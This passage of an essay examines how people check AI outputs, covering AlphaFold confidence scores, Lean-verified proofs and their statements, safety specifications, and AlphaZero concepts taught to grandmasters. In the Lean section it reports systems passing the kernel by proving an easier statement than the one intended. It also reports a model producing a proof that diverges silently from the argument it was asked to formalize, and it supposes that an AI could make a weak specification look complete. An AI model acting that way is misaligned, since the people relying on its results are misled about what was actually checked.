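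Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3's confidence was higher when its training data included a protein of similar shape. They conclude that the score reflects the availability of similar examples more than the quality of the prediction, but their figures don't clearly support this. For single-chain proteins with unfamiliar sequences, confidence correlated at 0.51 with similarity to the closest training structure and at 0.59 with measured accuracy. A similar structure in the training data is also a sensible reason for confidence, if the new protein does fold the same way.

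The same difficulty arises with newer programs. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examines seven models that predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it, and calls deciding which predictions to trust a central challenge. It runs a model repeatedly and checks whether the predictions agree, which a user can do without understanding how the model works.

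### Misreadings and what designers did about them

For complexes of several proteins, AlphaFold reports a score called ipTM, which summarizes the expected errors between one protein chain and another. The score looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, write that people often take a high ipTM to mean a correspondingly high chance that the structure is correct. MYCIN's certainty factors were easy to misread in the same way.

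Sagadinov and colleagues measured the error in reading ipTM as a probability of success, using AlphaFold 3's predictions of antibodies attached to their targets. ipTM differed from the observed success rate by an average of 15 percentage points when success meant a prediction that was at least acceptable, and by 33 points when it meant a high-quality one. The same score cannot be the probability of both, because fewer predictions meet the stricter standard.

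Their remedy leaves AlphaFold alone. For each standard of quality t, they use predictions with known answers to fit a rule that converts a score s into

g(s) = P(quality ≥ t | s),

with the requirement that a higher score never gives a lower probability. This reduced the gaps to 3 points and 1 point. But a rule fitted to one collection of proteins can fail on another. When they applied a rule from a general set of complexes to 304 from the AlphaFold database, the gap for medium-quality predictions was 16 points, worse than the 9 points for the raw score. About 30 complexes with known structures were enough to fit a better rule. What a score of 0.8 means therefore depends on which proteins the reader is studying, and somebody has to supply that information.

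Both software and people can read AlphaFold's confidence scores backwards. AlphaFold stores pLDDT in a column that normally holds the B-factor, a measure of how blurred an atom's position is in an experiment. A high B-factor usually means an uncertain position, but a high pLDDT means a reliable one, so software that treated the scores as B-factors would give the least weight to the best parts of the prediction. The two major crystallography packages now convert the scores when they import a file, according to *AlphaFold two years on*. Colours can cause the same mistake. *Computational modelling of the equine arteritis virus GP5/M Dimer* shows high confidence in red and low confidence in blue. The paper explains its scheme, but a reader used to the database's colours could easily misread the figure.

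*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* describes an improved PAE viewer that lets users select part of the plot to highlight the matching regions of the structure. The database's 2025 redesign added a page on each protein's domains that includes the plot and lets users switch between colouring by domain and by pLDDT. This puts the warning about relative positions where someone interested in domains will look. Bertoni and colleagues say they designed the pages for both experts and non-experts, but they don't report testing whether people now make fewer mistakes.

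For complexes, the database's managers also decided which predictions to display. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* announced the addition of 1.7 million high-confidence pairs of identical proteins. Another 18 million lower-confidence pairs would be available only as a list and a bulk download. A casual visitor is less likely to mistake a poor prediction for a good one, but will also miss any correct structures among the 18 million.

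*Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* recommends that papers include both pLDDT and PAE, at least in a figure, for any prediction that isn't already in a database.

### A score without a reason

A low pLDDT can mean that part of a protein is naturally floppy or that AlphaFold lacked information, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. A biologist can get a clue from the number of related sequences the program had to work with. *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology* says that 50 to 100 are usually enough for a reasonable prediction, and that the score tends to fall where there are fewer. The database began publishing these sequence alignments in 2025. If a region has many related sequences and still scores 40, floppiness is the more likely explanation, but the reader has to know to check the alignment.

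High scores can also need explaining. The protein 4E-BP2 folds into a fixed shape only when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold 2 predicts the folded shape with high confidence, and the bound structure was in its training data. The prediction is accurate for the bound protein, but neither the picture nor the score shows that the fold depends on a partner. A reader who asked MYCIN WHY would at least have seen the condition its conclusion depended on.

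The format works well for predicting the shape of a natural protein. Users also ask other questions, such as whether a mutation will damage the protein, and get answers in the same format. Feldman and colleagues replaced residues in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible. With 20 per cent of the residues changed, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was 0.62, still above the 0.6 that researchers commonly treat as high. It is unlikely that most of the altered proteins would have kept their shape, though the team did not make them to check. *Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence* argues that knowing where such predictions are unreliable is the expert's job, because the model does not provide that knowledge.

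AlphaFold can make convincing mistakes even though it has no model of its readers. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts neat bundles of helices in regions that have no fixed shape, and these look like reasonable folds apart from their low confidence scores. Crystallographers often look for errors by checking whether a structure's angles are plausible, but AlphaFold 2's predictions do better on this test than experimental structures. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 0.2 per cent of the predicted side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5 per cent in the experimental structures. AlphaFold was trained on the same structures from which crystallographers learned what to expect, so plausible geometry is not an independent check on its predictions, as a new experiment would be. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but Terwilliger and colleagues advise biologists to confirm the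 details of a predicted structure in the laboratory.

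## Machine-checked proofs: output in a formal language

Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Much recent AI work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

### What the kernel checks

Every theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. Here is a very short one:

`theorem modus_ponens (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p`

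The statement is everything before `:=`. Its premises are two claims, P and Q, a proof `h` that P implies Q, and a proof `p` of P, and its conclusion is Q. The proof is `h p`. Lean treats `h` as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so `h p` means "apply `h` to `p`". The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that the result is a proof of Q and accepts the theorem. If the author had written only `p`, the kernel would have rejected it, because `p` is a proof of P rather than Q.

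A research proof consists of a huge number of steps like this one. Mathematicians rarely write them all out. They use tactics, programs that search for the small steps and fill them in, and AI systems often write proofs by trial and error. The kernel checks the finished proof even if a tactic has bugs or an AI system guesses wildly. One project listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, has the kernel recheck every contribution so that even a hostile contributor can't corrupt its library. Users still have to look out for the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and for extra axioms, assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, but software can search for both.

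The kernel contains no information about readers, and the system that writes the proof doesn't need any either. Flattery, which could win over the engineers in the transit example, has no effect on the kernel. Unlike Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit, this check doesn't depend on hiding the standard from the system. Even if the system has the kernel's full rules and practises against them at length, the check is still reliable, because the kernel accepts only valid proofs unless it has a bug.

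Machine-checked proofs make it easier to grade AI systems. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoid this difficulty by requiring answers in Lean. Their test consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent) with a budget of $300 per attempt. No expert has to grade the proofs, but the test still depends on the 68 problems being stated correctly in Lean. Lean's own public leaderboard also puts new problems through a careful review and uses a program to check the solutions.

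### Reading the statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person has to decide whether the statement means what everyone thinks it means.

In Lean, it is false that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n, though the claim looks too obvious to need a proof. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and its subtraction has to return a natural number for every pair of inputs. Lean's designers chose to return 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. So 0 − 1 is 0, and for n = 0 the claim becomes 0 < 0.

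| Statement | In ordinary arithmetic | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| For every natural number n, n − 1 < n | True | False, because of n = 0 |
| For every natural number n above 0, n − 1 < n | True | True |
| For every integer n, n − 1 < n | True | True |
| For some natural number n, n − 1 = n | False | True, because of n = 0 |

The mistake in the first row is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the statement and someone will eventually look into why. The mistake in the last row is more worrying because the statement is absurd but has a valid proof that the kernel will accept.

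A convention like this can also go unnoticed in a definition. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a text that defines a number as the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. The equation always has a solution, because x can be n and y can be 0, so the defined number doesn't exist. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore treats the missing number as 0, and every later theorem about it can pass the check.

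The best-known real mismatch began when a person left something out. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved questions, which Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 with no human help. Nguyễn (2025) opened a thread on a Lean discussion forum, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, by asking whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct before everyone went crazy. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run Aristotle, believed that the formal statement matched the problem as given on the website, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

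Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a sequence. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the easy solution within hours. The proof was valid, but it did not solve the problem Erdős had intended.

A mathematician who finds an open Erdős problem easy will suspect a misprint, because she knows Erdős would not have posed an easy problem as a challenge. The formal statement contains nothing about Erdős, so a system that works only from the statement has no basis for this suspicion.

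Some users now insist on writing the formal statement themselves instead of leaving it to an AI system. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that when Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize a proof for Erdős problem 367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". A system that writes both the statement and the proof can pass the kernel's check by choosing a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one.

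### Translating whole books

Writing formal statements by hand is practical for a single theorem but far too slow for a textbook. Several companies have therefore built systems for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language.

In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The kernel had accepted the code, but Lean experts soon found serious errors in it. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta claimed in its paper to have formalized 56 per cent of its target statements, but McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0 per cent. Brian Nugent looked at a book on algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had succeeded only with results already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Meta had relied mostly on other AI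 systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

McCarthy's figure is one reader's judgment of one book, and it soon stopped reflecting what AI systems could do. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its AI agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation had worked. By November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood. Axiom reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. Independent experts were satisfied with its work.

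Better AI systems probably explain much of the difference between Meta's result and Anthropic's, but the two projects also required very different amounts of human checking. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A person can compare that line with its Lean version in a few minutes, and the kernel checks the 13 million lines of proof. A textbook has many definitions and theorems, and someone has to compare each one with the original. The human work grows with the number of statements that readers care about, however long the proofs are.

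Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can ever translate all mathematical text faithfully. Their proof uses definitions like the one above, which make sense only if a certain number exists. Deciding in general whether such a number exists is harder than the halting problem (predicting whether a given program will ever stop), which Alan Turing proved no program can solve. People would also fail on the hardest of these definitions. The result doesn't imply that mistakes will be common in ordinary textbooks, where authors usually show that a thing exists before they use it.

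### A paper and a proof that don't match

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument that people read. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that wrongly factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who checked only that the kernel accepted the code would conclude that the written argument was sound.

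They found larger discrepancies in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the proof took 88 hours and that formalizing and verifying it in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed examination.

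OpenAI published a paper alongside the Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding theorem in Lean uses m + 5, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

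Such differences arise easily. The translating system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel tests only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, the system has to find a way around it, but nothing requires it to correct the paper. So a mathematician who reads OpenAI's paper to learn why the flow breaks down is reading an argument that the kernel never checked. The checked argument is in the Lean code, which few people will read. MYCIN's explanations were less illuminating than the paper, but they showed the rules the program had used.

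Translating the Lean proof back into English would suit readers better, but someone would still have to check that the English matched the code.

### Proofs that nobody understands

People wanted more than correctness from computer proofs long before AI systems wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and checked them in more than 1,000 hours of computer time. Many mathematicians were uneasy, partly because no person could check the calculation and partly because it didn't show why four colours are enough. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant, which removed the doubt about the calculation. But the formal proof still works through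 hundreds of cases, and reading them does little to explain why the answer is four.

Mathematicians now have the same complaint about many more results. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, quotes a number theorist whom it names as Dongryul Kim. He was glad that the result spared him some technical complications in his own work, but he wasn't sure that anyone understood the proof, and nobody had yet verified it. The article also reports a remark by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that answers now often arrive before explanations. Alpöge announced in November that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

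Kim can use a theorem as a step in his own work without an explanation of its proof, as long as he can rely on the theorem being true. A kernel's check would be enough for that. But he needs to understand the proof if he wants to use its ideas elsewhere. In a September 2026 declaration, more than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, similarly called solving problems a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding.

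So far, people have mostly been the ones to explain the proofs. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős problem #728*, rewrote a Lean proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle in ordinary mathematical prose so that more readers could follow it. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, describes a case that took ten days. GPT-6 Astra found a first proof of a conjecture on 27 September, and Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, spent those days with a colleague understanding and rewriting it. He posted his paper four hours after seeing that OpenAI had just published its own proof, and he says his paper is much better.

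Kogler and Sothanaphan know what other mathematicians will find obvious, which idea deserves a paragraph, and where a reader will get lost. The proof assistant can check a proof without knowing any of this. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, said in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that the company pairs proofs people can read with formal versions that a machine can check. The Navier–Stokes case suggests that someone should also compare the two versions.

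### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. If each family has one main result, the higher figure means that Lean's kernel has checked roughly 155 main results and more than 200 have only a prose proof.

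A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI credits its internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The kernel will not accept a step that depends on a wrong sign, which a tired referee can easily miss.

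The table lists what a reader of the release might want to know about a result, and who or what can establish it.

| Question | With a Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement true? | Kernel | – |
| Is it the problem people were asking about? | Expert who reads the statement | Expert who reads the manuscript |
| Is the written argument correct? | Expert who reads the manuscript | Expert who reads the manuscript |
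| Is the result new, and does it credit earlier work? | Expert who knows the field | Expert who knows the field |

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. Infobae reports that he expects most of them to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

In August, OpenAI had released an earlier batch of ten results, each with a Lean proof, and said that no one had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts faulted two of the most exciting results for using ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the October manuscripts he looked at gave better credit to earlier work.

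Many of the October manuscripts were also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data, not polished papers. A mathematician who gives up on a manuscript still knows that the formal theorem is true if there is a Lean proof, but otherwise she has learned almost nothing.

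Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. This is part of another million-dollar problem. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct, so nobody else can check the argument or the exact statement being proved.

### Beyond mathematics

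Some researchers hope to get similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave. A safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be an upper limit on the chance of failure:

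P(system violates S | M) ≤ ε,

where S is the specification, M is the world model and ε is a small number.

The verifier plays the same role as the kernel. It can establish that the limit follows from M and S, so a reader doesn't need to trust or understand the AI system that designed the product. But she does have to judge whether S covers what people mean by "safe" and whether M describes the real world well enough, whereas in mathematics a reader only has to check the statement.

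People leave things out of specifications even for simple software. Suppose a programmer specifies a program for sorting a list by requiring that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. She would not say this to a colleague, because informal requests leave a great deal unsaid.

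Engineers already do much of this work for bridges. A specification might require that under a given load of traffic and wind, the stress in every beam stay below a set fraction of what would break it, and that the chance of collapse be below one in a million per year. Engineers can write the stress requirement using building codes that record what went wrong with earlier bridges. The public and its representatives should decide how small the chance of collapse must be. A resident can understand "one in a million", but she has to rely on engineers to judge whether the model used to estimate that chance is any good.

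The model can omit something that matters. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed slightly from side to side. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further, and its managers closed it after two days. A proof based on a model without this effect would still have been valid. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification, and to overstate the effects where feasible. Modelers can easily overstate the weight of a crowd, but they can't overstate an effect that nobody has thought of. The bridge's model needed information about people, but only about how they walk.

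A drug is much harder. A specification might say that no more than one patient in 10,000 may have a serious reaction within a year. Somebody has to decide which reactions are serious and whether the patients include pregnant women and people who take other medicines. The right limit depends on the disease, since a risk unacceptable in a headache pill may be trivial in a treatment for a fatal cancer. These are judgments about what people mind, like the one behind MYCIN's tetracycline rule. Doctors, patients and regulators could write them down, but the verifier would still need a mathematical model of the human body good enough to predict rare reactions. Nobody has such a model, so researchers test drugs on people.

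An AI system could help write the specification. But a domain-restricted system may lack information about what people would object to, as with the planner that did not account for the grandmother's music collection. A system that has this information might also be able to make a weak specification look complete. In either case, people have to read the specification and judge it themselves, because a kernel cannot. This is easiest when the specification is short. For example, a nurse can read the requirement "The pump never delivers more than the dose set on the dial," and engineers could try to prove it for an infusion pump's software. The proof would not rule out the nurse setting the wrong dose.

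## AlphaZero: teaching grandmasters ideas from a system that never saw a human game

A chess engine can show that a move is good by winning with it, but a player who doesn't understand why the move works may learn nothing that helps in the next game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract reusable ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to world champions.

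DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules, with no human games or commentary. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations before the program picks a move. Nothing in its training concerned people, even as opponents. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas a human player may aim for positions that a tired or hurried opponent will handle badly.

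Although AlphaZero never saw a human game, some of what it learned is familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns in the network's internal activity. Schut and colleagues looked for the ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't.

AlphaZero could not have pointed these out. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which played Go, made a famously strange move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. It could estimate this because it had learned partly from human games. AlphaZero learned from none, so it has no basis for distinguishing moves that would surprise people from obvious ones, and the researchers had to supply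 the comparison with human play.

### Finding a concept that has no name

Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, v, for those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results measures how strongly the concept is present.

They had no labelled examples of unknown concepts, so they used AlphaZero's search. From any position, the search examines many sequences of moves, keeps one and rejects the others. If there is a reason for the choice, something should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Write z⁺ₜ for the layer's numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for the same point in a rejected line. The researchers looked for the v that

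minimizes ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, so that the concept depends on only a few of the numbers. (The method also needs a margin or some other rule to exclude a v made entirely of zeros, which satisfies every inequality.) When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

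Suppose a layer had only three numbers. Along the chosen line they are (4, 7, 1) and then (3, 8, 2), while along the rejected line they are (4, 5, 1) and then (5, 5, 2). The second number is higher on the chosen line both times, so the weights (0, 1, 0) separate the two lines, even if nobody knows what the second number stands for. The two layers the researchers searched have 16,384 numbers each. The researchers compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, which made v less likely to capture noise.

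### Filters for teachable and new concepts

Most of the resulting vectors are useless for teaching because they either represent ideas every player knows or apply only to the position they came from.

To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers first used each vector to collect prototypes, which are other positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then needed a student that understood chess but not the concept, so they used an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than one in five prototypes. They trained this student to match the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

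The students that studied prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set, they played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further iterations of self-play. Requiring a student that started with so little knowledge of the concept eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

To find new concepts, the researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that any concept they found was one the program had learned late. They then ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in its activity for each set. A concept passed as new if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This test removed 27.1 per cent of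 the concepts that had passed the earlier test of teachability. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability test, and about 17 of those would also pass as new.

"New" means poorly represented in the games grandmasters have played. A grandmaster may still know an idea that rarely comes up or that opponents never allow. AlphaZero's games and the human games were also quite similar by this measure. In one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent.

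### A puzzle and its solution

The surviving prototypes became puzzles, each a position with AlphaZero's move as the answer. In one, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster who tried it put the bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all.

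The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king less secure, even though White seems to have given Black a free pawn move. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, White soon gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White still stands better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. Every player knows about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but it is much rarer to provoke a weakness to prepare a sacrifice whose benefits emerge only slowly.

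### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each person. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved a new set based on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one.

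| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes here are calculated from the counts, but the paper gives a gain of 6 for the fourth grandmaster. The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. The player who missed the bishop move initially solved none of the four puzzles for that concept, then solved two of the four new ones.

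The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a move as "something new". They also found the ideas hard. One position was "very complicated", and a grandmaster who had already seen AlphaZero's solution to another position still thought the idea was "hard to spot". A grandmaster called a plan to push a pawn in front of White's own king "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and ask for a larger study. If learning played no part and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve one time in 16. The researchers also report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that error is too small to fit their own counts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles.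 Even if the changes were as uniform as those figures allow, the standard error would be about 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, not seven, which makes it decent but not strong evidence from a small sample.

A bigger weakness is that all four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines, so there was no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which guards against a systematic difference in difficulty, but the grandmasters may still have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely with players who constantly look for unobvious ideas. They had dealt with the same problem in their student networks by training some on random positions. Having a few more grandmasters study AlphaZero's play in random positions would have provided the same comparison, although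 there are few players at that level to recruit.

The scoring also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as understanding, since a grandmaster could find the right move for the wrong reason. Still, this is a better test than asking people whether an explanation made sense. The LISP user who took "generalized variable" to mean a global variable would have felt satisfied with the explanation. A grandmaster who draws the wrong lesson from four examples will probably fail on the next four.

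### Where the knowledge of people was

AlphaZero explained nothing in words. The researchers showed the grandmasters its moves and continuations because that was simple and avoided errors in generated descriptions. They wrote the paper's descriptions of the concepts themselves, and they warn that these may not capture the concepts' full depth. To get a rough idea of what one concept meant, they measured its connections to concepts that people had already labelled and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) have a similar concern about interpretation. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, they extract patterns of interacting stones from a Go network for people to study. They want mathematical support for whatever a player learns, because an intuitive reading of a network's play can be plausible but wrong.

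The researchers used most of their knowledge about human players to select the puzzles. They knew that chess players train on themed puzzles, and they estimated what grandmasters already know from the record of their games.

The student network stood in for a human learner, yet it contained no information about humans. The researchers worked on the assumption that if half-trained AlphaZero could learn an idea from examples, a grandmaster could too. This seemed to hold for eight of the 13 concepts, though four puzzles per concept are too few to judge any single one. The assumption might fail completely with ordinary players. Schut and colleagues chose the strongest players they could find because they expected only people at the frontier of chess to learn this material, and they say others may need a different teaching method.

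The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what four positions had in common, using decades of chess experience that played no part in AlphaZero's training. They couldn't ask it questions. A player who asks why his own move is worse wants a contrastive explanation, the kind Miller found people usually want. AlphaZero could provide one without any model of the player, by playing against the move. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this in future work.

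### Evidence from Go, and an attempt in medicine

Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the grandmasters' individual answers are private. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation, would be the obvious substitute for AlphaZero.

Go offers evidence on a larger scale, with something like the control group missing from the AlphaZero study. Strong Go engines became freely available in 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' moves, after years of little change, rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among young players. Shin and colleagues compared players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the engines, with players who did, and only those with access improved significantly. Those players had an engine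 that would evaluate any move they tried, but no researchers choosing puzzles for them.

Better moves could come from memorizing the engine's choices. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* hypothesizes that people copy AI solutions and pass them on, citing a sharp shift in human play towards the engines' since 2017. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* points to a marked rise in new opening ideas between 2018 and 2021 as evidence against pure copying. The chess study tested for memorization more directly, since the grandmasters' final puzzles were positions they hadn't studied.

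It is unclear how far the lessons extend. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) criticizes Schut and colleagues for studying only standard chess. It examines a different network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Some of AlphaZero's concepts may also depend on familiar patterns, but they would still be useful to grandmasters, who mostly play standard chess.

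Scientists have no AlphaZero to check answers against, so they need another way to test an idea taken from a network. Goodfire, a company that McGrath had joined by 2025, studied Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's researchers concluded that how the DNA breaks into fragments was a useful signal, and they built a simple, interpretable classifier on it. They report that it generalized better to a separate group of patients than previously published kinds of marker. The trade publication GEN notes that the fragments reflect processes such as how a cell died, which gives biologists something to investigate. The claim is the company's own, but other laboratories can test it on new patients without understanding Pleiades.

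### The case for a tutor that models its student

Language models can now justify their actions in English, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes, and some researchers train models to describe a network's internal states in words. But ordinary words may not be enough. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses the AlphaZero study to argue that people need new words for concepts that only machines have.

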